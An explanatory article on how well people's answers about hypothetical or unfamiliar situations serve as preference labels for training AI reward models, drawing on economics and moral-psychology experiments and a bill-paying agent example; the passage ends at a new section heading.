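# How reliable are people's judgments about hypothetical and unfamiliar situations when they are used to teach AI systems preferences?

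## Asking people about situations they have never met

Developers teach many AI systems how to behave by asking people what they prefer. A person, called the respondent, sees two possible behaviours, such as two replies from a chatbot or two paths for a robot arm, and picks the better one. The question is called a preference query, and the recorded answer is a label. The developers collect thousands of labels and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them by scoring how good people would judge each behaviour to be. They then train the AI system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

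Labels matter a great deal when the system must act in situations its training did not contain. Someone has to say beforehand what they would want in those situations, usually without having been in them either. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers had studied such answers for decades before anyone trained a reward model on them, and they found several ways the answers go wrong.

### From choices to a reward model

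The usual mathematics comes from two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Suppose a respondent compares behaviours A and B. The probability that she picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are utilities, numbers for how good she considers each behaviour, and exp is the exponential function. β (beta) is a number, zero or greater, for how closely her choices follow her utilities. At β = 0, she is equally likely to pick either behaviour. At a very large β, she almost always picks the one with the higher utility, even if the difference is small. At β = 1, she has a 73% chance of picking A if its utility is one unit higher than B's, and an 88% chance if it is two units higher.

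Developers train a reward model by using this formula to infer utilities from respondents' choices. For each label, they take the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the behaviour the respondent picked, and they adjust the model to maximise the sum of these logarithms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

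The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change the fit. The scores have no natural unit either, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a respondent has mild preferences and chooses carefully or has strong preferences and chooses carelessly.

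*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further conditions that the formula requires. Preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number must represent the value of each option, only the difference between these numbers may affect the choice, and choices must be independent of one another. The guide adds that real labels often violate these conditions. Some researchers loosen them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robot teaching, Merker, Walker and Bobu give each feature of a behaviour its own β, so that a feature the respondent paid no attention to drops out of the calculation. But this still makes the deeper assumption that the utilities existed before anyone asked about them.

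### Why designers leave familiar ground

Asking only about situations that respondents know well can leave their preferences ambiguous, because the same labels can fit several preferences that differ only in other situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can stay on a track or divert to another, and people may be standing on either. One respondent judges only by the number of people harmed, while another thinks diverting a train into a bystander is wrong even if it saves more lives. Both give the same label when one of the tracks is empty, or when fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. Their labels differ only when the current track holds more people and the other is not empty. A designer who never asks about that rare case cannot know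 which of the two preferences the system has learned.

A household example shows the same gap on a smaller scale. A family owns an AI agent that pays the family's bills. The agent finds an invoice that looks suspicious because it lists new bank details for a familiar supplier, but leaving it unpaid would stop a medicine delivery. The designers want to decide before they sell the product whether the agent should pay or hold the payment and ask, so they put the question to a respondent who has never owned such an agent.

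Suppose labels already exist for two easier cases. Respondents want the agent to pay a genuine invoice for medicine and to hold a suspicious invoice for a magazine that nobody reads. Let m be the harm of a missed medicine delivery and f the expected loss from paying a suspicious invoice. These labels show that m and f are both greater than zero. The hard case, a suspicious invoice for medicine, depends on whether m is greater than f, and the easy labels are consistent with either answer. The sizes of m and f are also hard to estimate from respondents' mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, respondents make more mistakes when the difference in utility is smaller, so the mistake rate would in principle reveal both sizes. But nearly everyone answers the easy cases alike, and the few stray labels probably reflect respondents' tiredness more than their views on medicine or fraud.

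If designers don't ask people about unfamiliar situations, something close to accident determines how the system judges them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same labels for summaries of online posts, changing only the random seeds. On new summaries similar to those in the training data, the models were about equally accurate. Those of the largest of the three sizes agreed with human labels 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models picked the best of 16 newly generated summaries, two models whose initial training began from different seeds chose different winners more than half the time. Near-ties must explain some of this disagreement, but not all, because models from other seeds also scored the winners significantly lower than the model that had picked them. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those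 it encounters in use is called distribution shift. These models were small by current standards, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in strong models that had learned from weak preference labels. They did well on the dataset the labels came from but failed to transfer to others.

So designers have good reason to ask about unfamiliar cases, but this means asking people who have not met them. The respondent in the example is ordinary in this respect. *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey of 5,026 people carried out in April 2026 for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 16% of consumers used AI for some personal finance task, mostly to explain information or suggest what to do. Of those users, 14% gave an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about one consumer in fifty, and giving an AI access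 does not go as far as letting it pay the bills.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 imagined agent tasks and told anyone who had never done a task to answer hypothetically. For personal finance, 17% of answers were to delegate the entire task and 19% were to delegate none of it. People who had already used AI for a given task wanted more of it automated. Using AI may have changed their minds, or people who already favored automation may have been more likely to try it. Wheeler and colleagues warn that stated preferences may shift once people experience real errors and benefits.

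The respondent has trouble imagining a situation, which is a different problem from having trouble checking complicated work. If the agent handed her a reconciliation of five years of household accounts, she might be unable to tell whether it was correct, but an accountant could. Researchers study that problem under the name scalable oversight and look for better ways to inspect the work. With the invoice, two sentences cover every relevant fact, but she doesn't know what she would want, and no accountant can tell her. This makes an answer about an unfamiliar situation doubtful, even when the respondent understands the question perfectly.

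### Four ways to go wrong

Say the respondent answers "hold the payment and ask me". There are at least four reasons to hesitate before training on that label.

Hypothetical bias is the systematic gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they actually choose or pay when the choice is binding. A respondent can favor caution on a questionnaire without bearing the consequences, but she might tell the agent to pay if her own tablets were running out.

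An affective forecast is a prediction of one's own future feelings, and an affective forecasting error is the difference between that prediction and what one later feels. Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. For example, the respondent may choose to hold because she expects to feel ashamed for months if she falls for a fraud, when she would actually stop thinking about it within two weeks.

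People form a constructed preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to, rather than recalling it from memory. The word "suspicious" brings fraud to mind. If the question had opened with the medicine, the same respondent might have said "pay". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such answers give partial information about which considerations the person gives weight to, but do not transfer cleanly to new contexts.

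A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. For example, a respondent who has never cared how payment software treats invoices may still pick one of the two options on a form to be helpful.

The Bradley-Terry formula cannot distinguish a weak preference shared by everyone from a mix of firm preferences and random answers. Suppose 75% of labels favour holding the payment. The formula converts this into a value of about 1.1 for β times the difference in utility. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when a single person picks one option in 75% of contexts, this can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. But the labels would also split 75% to 25%, and the fitted utilities would be the same, if half the respondents firmly wanted the agent to hold the payment and the other half had no view and chose at random. Half the people would then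 have no preference for the agent to respect. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about this for value-laden and unfamiliar questions; they expect stable preferences where one reply is plainly better than another.

### Four tests of an answer

Nobody can read a utility off a respondent directly. What researchers can do is compare her answer with other answers and with later events, by asking four things:

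1. Does she repeat the answer when someone repeats the question?
2. Does the answer survive a change of wording or of method, for instance from choosing between options to rating each one?
3. Does it match what she does when the choice is real?
4. Does it match her verdict after she has lived with the result?

The last of these compares a person's rating before learning the consequences (a foresight rating) with her rating afterwards (a hindsight rating). Ghafouri and colleagues list close equivalents of the other three among the marks of a genuine preference. They also include coherence with the person's related attitudes.

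Asking the same question twice is the easiest test, but consistent answers are easy to overrate. If every respondent answered at random with an 80% chance of saying "hold", 68% of them would still give the same answer both times (0.8² + 0.2²). A respondent can also be consistent while judging the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", so the labels agree from one occasion to the next without measuring what the designers had in mind. Likewise, someone who reads "suspicious" as "probably a clerical slip" will say "pay" every time, and her answers won't show how she weighs fraud against medicine.

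Changing an answer is not always a bad sign either. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studied an AI agent for advance care planning, in which people set out the medical care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference over five rounds of imagined scenarios. Their lifestyle values mostly held steady, but their goals of care and trade-offs between pain and cost changed, especially after a scenario raised something new, such as dependency on others or the price of treatment. These changes look at least partly like learning. Some participants also changed a setting to steer the agent, so not every revision was a change of mind.

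The method used to learn people's preferences can matter even when the situation is easy to picture and real money is at stake. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants next made 13 new choices of their own, any of which might determine their bonus. An agent that had seen a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent that had read the written instructions predicted 71%. The gap was small, but an agent needed to see only two choices to predict as well as one that had read the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote about the same choice problems did about as well as the choices, which points mainly to people's difficulty in describing their preferences. When participants had to pick one of the two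 agents, they picked the more accurate one no more reliably than chance.

A person's answer to a hypothetical question can match what they later choose but not what they later judge to be right, or the reverse. Suppose a respondent says "hold" on two occasions and under two wordings, then buys the agent and leaves it set to hold. The invoice turns out to be genuine, she goes three days without her tablets, and she wishes the agent had paid. Her neighbour also said "hold", but when the alert arrived in the middle of a working day, he told the agent to pay. He lost the money and concluded that his original answer had been right. Which comparison should count depends on whether the agent is meant to serve people's choices in the moment or their judgment afterwards, and researchers cannot settle that by measurement. Both verdicts also depend a good deal on luck. If her invoice had been fraudulent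 and his genuine, each might have defended the opposite policy.

Researchers can easily repeat or reword a question, but they can observe a real choice or a later judgment only if the situation occurs, which it hasn't for a product that nobody owns yet. Economists can partly get around this by using money to make an imagined choice binding immediately.

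## Hypothetical choices compared with binding ones

The simplest way to test hypothetical answers is to compare two similar groups of people. The experimenter asks the first group the most they would pay for something, such as a jar of honey, without charging anyone. She asks the second group the same question, but they may have to pay based on their answers. If the first group's average is $9 and the second's is $6, the ratio of stated to real value is 1.5, so the hypothetical answers are 50% too high.

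The second group also needs a reason to answer truthfully, since buyers normally gain by naming a low price. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe several procedures that remove this incentive. In one of them, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, each person names her maximum price and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than her maximum, and otherwise she can't buy. If the honey is worth $6 to her, her best answer is therefore $6. If she says $8 and the draw is $7, she pays a dollar more than the honey is worth to her. If she says $4 and the draw is $5, she misses the chance to buy it for a dollar less than it is worth to her.

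### How large the gap is

Economists have pooled hundreds of these comparisons in meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) examined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of only 1.35. For *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), Penn and Hu went through more than 500 articles to assemble the largest collection. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) used a model that allows for several results coming from the same study. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only private goods, which people buy for themselves,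 and not public goods such as cleaner rivers.

| Meta-analysis | Sample | Ratio of stated to real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 comparisons | mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies, about 900 comparisons | almost 2 overall |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21, from averaged logarithms |
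| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

These results are closer than they look, because a few extreme experiments pull the means up. Suppose ten experiments give ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 14. The median is 1.35 and the mean is 2.6, the same figures that Murphy and colleagues found in real data, where the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08. Without the 14, the mean drops to 1.33 but the median only to 1.3. Schmidt and Bijmolt reduced the effect of extreme values by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back, which would give 1.65 for all ten ratios in the example. They also dropped two outliers, including an experiment in which the stated value was $109 and the real one $12.

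The reviewers also chose their studies differently. Murphy and colleagues point out that List and Gallet included eight comparisons of how much people would accept to give something up. Two of these, both from one study, had ratios at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study had measured stated and real values by different methods, so Murphy and colleagues included only studies that used the same method for both. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, roughly a third of the comparisons came from experiments designed to reduce the bias. These had a median ratio of 1.08, compared with 1.58 for the rest. Someone who asks an ordinary hypothetical question about money can therefore expect answers perhaps 20% to 60% too high, with a small chance that they are several times too high.

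The gap also varies with the good being valued. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a real value of $3.89 from a stated value of $7.18, and a real value of $10.24 from a stated value of $26.55, so the ratio of stated to real value rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Schmidt and Bijmolt predict that when researchers ask people directly what they would pay, people overstate the price by 9% for everyday goods and by 28% for specialty goods, which they take a lot of trouble to choose. For both kinds of goods, the overstatement was about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred the price from a series of choices between products. This surprised Schmidt and Bijmolt, because many marketing researchers prefer such choices because they resemble real shopping.

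In some studies, the gap between hypothetical and real choices disappears or reverses. Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, found that the original researchers had reported a significant gap in about 60% of 225 comparisons. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, asked people how much money they would take for a container of honey and found no significant difference between stated and real amounts. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed experiments in which people choose among options with several features. They conclude that the bias is undeniable there too, but define it without assuming a direction because the direction differs between fields. Transport researchers, for instance, often find that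 people value saving travel time less in surveys than on real journeys.

### Why the answers differ

People who answer a hypothetical question don't have to give up anything for the option they choose. They may ignore their budget, put little thought into the question, or say what makes them look generous. But these explanations don't predict when hypothetical choices will differ little from binding ones.

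Two economists, Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, argued in 2007 that researchers should ask whether respondents believe their answers could affect anything. A survey is consequential if respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might influence it. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, turned the argument into a short proof. Suppose a respondent votes on a public project that would cost her some money. Let p_yes be the probability that the project goes ahead if she votes yes, and p_no the probability if she votes no. Her expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

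(p_yes − p_no) × (U_project − U_nothing)

where the two utilities are what she gets with the project, after paying for it, and without it. If her vote makes the project even slightly more likely, the first bracket is positive, so she gains by voting yes exactly when she wants the project at that price. If her vote changes nothing, the first bracket is zero and every answer is equally good for her. The theory then says nothing about what she will answer.

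The proof requires that the respondent cares about the outcome, that the authority can make her pay, that she faces a single yes-or-no vote on one project, and that more yes votes make the project more likely. Without these conditions, even a respondent who takes the survey seriously may have a reason to mislead. If a company asks whether she would buy a new product, saying yes may help get it into shops, and she can still decide later not to buy it. Little and colleagues expected more bias in such cases, and in their data a vote on a public good was about 31 percentage points less likely to show a significant gap than a yes-or-no question about buying a private good. But if she thinks the company is using the survey to set the price, she has a reason to understate what she would pay.

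Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 volunteers in Quebec, who each voted on 12 tree-planting projects. For three of the four groups, the experimenters could carry out one of the projects and collect between C$10 and C$75 from each participant. The fourth group paid nothing, but knew that a government agency would receive the results. For a medium-sized project, average willingness to pay was C$45.05 in the main paying group and 32% higher, at C$59.63, in the group that paid nothing. The difference between paying and non-paying groups was no longer significant among participants who thought their votes had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

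This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The fourth group had only 55 members before exclusions, and a real gap is harder to detect in a smaller group. The researchers also didn't assign the belief at random, so people who expect a government agency to listen to them may simply answer more carefully.

### Warnings and follow-up questions

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias without making people pay. One method, which economists call cheap talk, is to tell respondents before the question that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and to ask them to try to avoid this. Another, the certainty follow-up, is to ask respondents who say yes how sure they are, and to count an unsure yes as a no.

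In Little and colleagues' data, warnings lowered the probability of a significant gap by about 44 percentage points and certainty follow-ups lowered it by about 68. Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that both remedies reduce the size of the bias, as does telling people that their answers have consequences. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) reports that warnings have a larger effect when the bias is larger, which may explain why some experimenters saw no effect. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports strong evidence that certainty follow-ups can eliminate the bias or even overcorrect it.

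Counting only confident yes answers can easily overcorrect for the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would buy something for $10, but only 40 of 100 buy it in a comparable group that has to pay. Of the 60, 42 rate their certainty at 7 or more out of 10, and 25 rate it at 9 or more. Counting everyone below 7 as a no gives 42 buyers, which is close to the actual 40. A cutoff of 9 gives 25, which is 15 too few and almost as large an error as the original 20 too many. The researcher can tell which cutoff is better only because she has the paying group to compare with.

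Both remedies also depend on knowing which way people err. Researchers have decades of evidence that careless answers about prices are usually too high. But if a respondent isn't sure whether an AI agent should pay a suspicious invoice for medicine or hold it, the survey designer has no obvious answer to move her towards. Warning her that people are too cautious in surveys would only steer her towards the designer's own guess.

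### When real money changes little

For some kinds of decisions, paying people barely changes the average answer. According to a 2022 meta-analysis quoted in a call for papers in the journal Experimental Economics, real and hypothetical rewards made no systematic difference to discount rates, which measure how much people prefer money now to money later. Other researchers have reported similar results for choices between safer and riskier lotteries. Respondents have less to gain from giving flattering or strategic answers to these questions, and most people can easily imagine receiving $50 next month.

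Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, objects that equal averages can hide a bias. Suppose researchers describe the suspicious invoice in two ways, mentioning either fraud or medicine first. When the stakes are hypothetical, 90% of people say "hold" if fraud comes first and 70% if medicine does. When real money is at risk, 80% say "hold" either way. The average is 80% in both groups, so real stakes seem to make no difference, even though the order of the facts shifts hypothetical answers by 20 points. Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and some other feature. The bias in the average answer was often a poor guide to the bias in that feature's effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign. This matters for reward models because they have to learn how people's judgments change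 from one situation to another.

Some experiments may also have found no difference because participants didn't realise the money was imaginary. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) compared real and hypothetical payments in a game where one person divides a sum of money with another. The paper also reports a separate study of 299 people, in which many who had read the usual hypothetical instructions still expected to be paid. The confusion eased only when the instructions said outright that the money was not real.

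Real payment can also affect how hard people work. In the preprint *real incentives really matter*, participants put in a little more effort for hypothetical rewards than for none, but far less than for real ones. A respondent who thinks less carefully may still answer an easy question correctly, but careful thought probably matters more for a question she has never considered.

### Deciding in advance for every case

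Designers who ask what an agent should do in an unusual case want an instruction that will apply if the case ever comes up. Experimental economists have a close equivalent, the strategy method. A participant states beforehand what she would do in each situation that could arise in a game, and the experimenter carries out her instruction, with real money, for the situation that does arise. Her answers are binding, although most of them concern situations that will never happen. For example, if another player may offer her between $0 and $10, she marks every offer she would accept before she sees the real one.

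In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method, in which people decide in advance, and the ordinary method, in which they respond to what has actually happened. Sixteen comparisons showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine gave mixed results. Whenever researchers found with the strategy method that a feature of a game changed behaviour, they found the same effect with the ordinary method. This is good evidence that people can often decide in advance. But the games had a few simple rules and participants knew exactly what each choice would pay, whereas an instruction about a suspicious invoice has to cover circumstances that nobody has listed.

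People are worse at drawing conclusions from an event they have to imagine than from one they have seen. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa showed this in a voting experiment published in 2014. Each participant voted alongside two computers on whether a hidden ball was red or blue, and the majority decided. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each computer sometimes voted blue and sometimes red. A participant's vote therefore mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so she should always have voted blue. Between 50% and 80% of participants failed to do this, depending on how much feedback they received. Participants who saw the computers' votes before casting their own were much better at drawing the right conclusion, so the difficulty lay in imagining the disagreement.

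Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa found in 2019 that uncertainty itself makes it harder to reason about hypothetical cases. In their game, roughly, a buyer makes an offer for a company that is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer doesn't know the company's value, and the owner sells if the offer is at least what the company is worth to him. Offering 20 buys only the cheaper company and earns 10. Offering 120 buys either one, earning 60 on the more valuable company but losing 90 on the cheaper one, so 20 is the better offer. In a second version, both companies exist and the buyer names one price that applies to each. The arithmetic is the same, but participants chose the better price more often.

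A preference query can require the same kind of reasoning. Suppose 1% of a family's invoices are fraudulent, and the bill-paying agent asks for instructions only when its security check flags an invoice. The check flags 90% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 invoices, it flags 90 fraudulent and 495 genuine ones, so a flagged invoice has about a 15% chance of being fraudulent. A respondent who thinks only about how rare fraud is may say "pay", even though she would want the agent to hold an invoice with a 15% chance of fraud. Her answer would then be recorded as a preference, although it came from a mistake about probabilities. Designers can prevent this mistake by telling her the 15% figure, if they know it. The experiments give less reason to doubt her answer once she has the figure, because they tested whether people could find the best option, not whether they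 knew what they wanted.

### From prices to AI labels

At least one group has used hypothetical prices as labels. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that a system trained only on which chatbot reply people prefer can't distinguish a corrected medical error from a corrected spelling mistake. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to improve one reply into another, for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. The labelers paid nothing, though Whitfill and Slocum note that collecting the money would have been ideal. They call such questions a robust way to measure how strong preferences are and cite Schmidt and Bijmolt, among others, in support, although Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical answers overstated what people would pay by 21%.

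That overstatement might not matter, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's answers. If she inflates everything by 21%, the inflation cancels out, but it doesn't if she inflates large amounts more than small ones. On the curve that Murphy and colleagues fitted, the stated values of $26.55 and $7.18 differ by a factor of 3.7, but the predicted real values differ by a factor of only 2.6. A system trained on the stated values would give too much weight to the larger improvement. The curve compares different goods in different studies, so it is only a rough guide to how one labeler would answer. Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This is evidence that the amounts follow a pattern, but it can't show whether people would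 pay them.

Labels that record a plain choice may be less affected by exaggeration. Vossler and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments usually overstated the total value of a good but valued an extra feature about correctly. Choosing between two replies is similar to valuing an extra feature, because exaggeration that raises both replies equally doesn't change which one is preferred. Even so, the non-paying group in their own study overvalued two of the three features of the tree-planting projects, the length of the planting and the number of rows. For the bill-paying agent, exaggeration may raise only the cautious option, because respondents give up nothing by choosing caution.

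Labels for hypothetical choices also tend to fail the first of Carson and Groves's conditions, that respondents care about the outcome. Labelers usually receive a wage, but it seldom depends on whether they would make the same choice in real life, and many will never use the system they help train. They may believe that their labels will influence the system and still have little reason to care how it handles a task such as processing an invoice.

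The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to the judgments used to teach AI systems. Most of the experiments concerned things people could easily picture, such as strawberries, an electric juicer or a hunting permit. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected a larger gap for innovative products but found no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring. But researchers can measure a real price only if they have a finished product to sell, so even the innovations in their data already existed. And a respondent who chooses between paying and holding an invoice doesn't name a price, so the 21% overstatement can't be applied to her answer.

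Haghani and colleagues face the same problem with self-driving cars. Researchers have run many surveys on what people would pay for one, but it is unclear how to check the answers with the usual methods. They suggest questioning one group straight after a test drive and comparing its answers with those of people who have only read about the cars. Designers of a bill-paying agent could similarly let some families use a trial version for a month before asking them about suspicious invoices. Few of those families would encounter a real fraud in that time, so the designers would probably have to stage one.

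## What people say they would do and what they do

Checking what people say they would do against what they actually do is harder to arrange when the question isn't about price. Psychologists usually describe a situation to one group and put a second group in it.

### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to a stranger in another room. Spending £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the money a participant had kept into as much as £200. The stranger was working with the researchers and the video of the shocks was prerecorded, but the researchers excluded anyone who seriously doubted the set-up.

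Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep, on average, £1.53 of the £20. The people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. A separate group of 88 people predicted the direction of this gap, and 74% wrongly expected participants to protect the stranger more when the shocks were real.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then closed the gap with no money at stake by making the imaginary version more detailed for three new groups. The first group got a longer description, the second went through the 20 rounds on a computer, and the third went through almost the whole laboratory procedure, including meeting the stranger and feeling a mild sample shock. People kept more money with each increase in detail, and the 15 people in the third group kept about as much as those playing for real money.

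The groups were small, and the versions differed in more than how much detail they gave. People who read the short description said whether they would spend their £20 to spare the other volunteer or keep it. Participants in the laboratory made 20 decisions and could compromise in each one, which probably accounts for part of the gap. They also felt a sample shock. Those in the real version rated its pain at 3.25 out of 10 on average, so they may have concluded that even the stronger shocks were bearable. Someone who only reads the words "painful electric shocks" may imagine something worse.

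### Trolley problems with something at stake

Most research on imagined moral choices uses the trolley problem. In one version, the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave the dilemma to 20 people as text and to another 20 in virtual reality, where they could push the man using a joystick. Of those who read it, 20% considered pushing the man acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 70% pushed him. A second study with a different population also found more pushing in virtual reality.

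The difference is large even for such small groups, but nobody was in danger in either version. Some people may push a figure in a simulation just to see what happens. A recorded voice also suggested pushing the man and told participants to do it now if they were going to. Virtual reality may get people to act more as they really would, or it may only be a more vivid hypothetical question.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied whether people's moral judgments depend on the role of the person who makes the decision. They moved the trolley problem to a more familiar setting that they could also stage in a laboratory. When people imagined this setting, role had the opposite effect to the one it has in the standard trolley problem. When the decisions were real, the effect returned to its original direction for one kind of judgment and disappeared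 for another. Fitzgerald found a similar distortion in experiments with money. But Gold and colleagues measured what people thought of a real decision, not what they would do themselves.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared what some students did when faced with a choice with what others said they would do. A student entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Of the 83 who only read about it, 34% said they would not press it.

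In this experiment and the two by FeldmanHall's and Francis's teams, people were more willing to cause harm than the imagined choices suggested, but their reasons differed. FeldmanHall's participants did it for money, while the students with the mice and the people on the virtual footbridge did it to spare a larger number from harm. Designers therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by assuming that people overstate their kindness.

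Bostyn and colleagues also reported that hypothetical answers did not predict what individuals did. Both groups had rated how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several in ten imagined dilemmas. Among students who only read about the mice, higher ratings went with higher odds of pressing the button, by a factor of 2.14. Among those in the room with the mice, the factor was 1.35, which could be due to chance. Whether the ratings predicted real choices worse than imagined ones depends on the difference between these factors, which Evans and Brandt (2019) set out to test in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*. On a logarithmic scale, the factors differ by 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.50. That difference is too uncertain to show that the ratings predicted real choices any worse.

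Another weakness is that the students were, on average, 55% certain that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable anyway, and that leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

### Real shocks to real people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice. Across two studies, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real, painful but safe shock or redirect it to a third person. They had answered traditional imagined dilemmas two weeks earlier. The paper reports that those answers "moderately" predicted real choices, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection very modest. The larger experiment found a link that the mouse experiment had missed. Its main weakness is that the people who received the shocks had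 agreed to take part, unlike the victims in a trolley problem.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, and according to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict the second. Both findings can be true if most people favoured the same option each time. If 79% chose that option in each round and the two choices were unrelated, 33% of people would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

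Many participants switched for a reason, even though their answers look random. They wanted to spread the pain fairly, and some people had already suffered by the second round. Others gave reasons that the usual theories leave out, such as that two people in pain at least have each other. A preference query that doesn't mention who has already been hurt would omit the fact that decided the choice for many of those who switched.

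Answers to imagined dilemmas can also predict choices several years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered imagined trolley problems four to five years earlier and had them decide whose $1 bonuses a trolley would destroy. People who had consistently minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than others to consistently minimise lost bonuses. When Dickinson looked only at dilemmas with someone on both tracks, the difference shrank to 7 points and could have been due to chance. Losing a dollar is a very mild harm, so the result may not extend to serious ones.

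### A different way of deciding, or a lower threshold?

Bostyn and colleagues called pressing the button a "consequentialist" decision, meaning one based on outcomes, and leaving it alone a "deontological" one, meaning one based on a rule against causing harm. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that a choice doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone may leave the button alone because she freezes, chooses at random or tries to weigh the outcomes and makes a mistake. Similarly, a label such as "hold the payment" doesn't reveal why someone chose it.

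Quinlan and Cohen suggest a simpler explanation of the mouse result. People may weigh the options the same way whether the mice are real or imagined, but need less persuading to act when the mice are real. Psychologists call this a change in response bias. In the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1, the rise from 66% to 84% of people pressing the button is equivalent to adding about 1 to the utility of acting.

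If making a dilemma real added the same amount to everyone's answers in every case, hypothetical answers would still put people and cases in the right order, and designers could correct them all by one number. Quinlan and Cohen raise this uniform effect as a possibility but did not test it on the mouse data. Designers would also need real choices of the same kind to estimate the number.

### Standing up to prejudice

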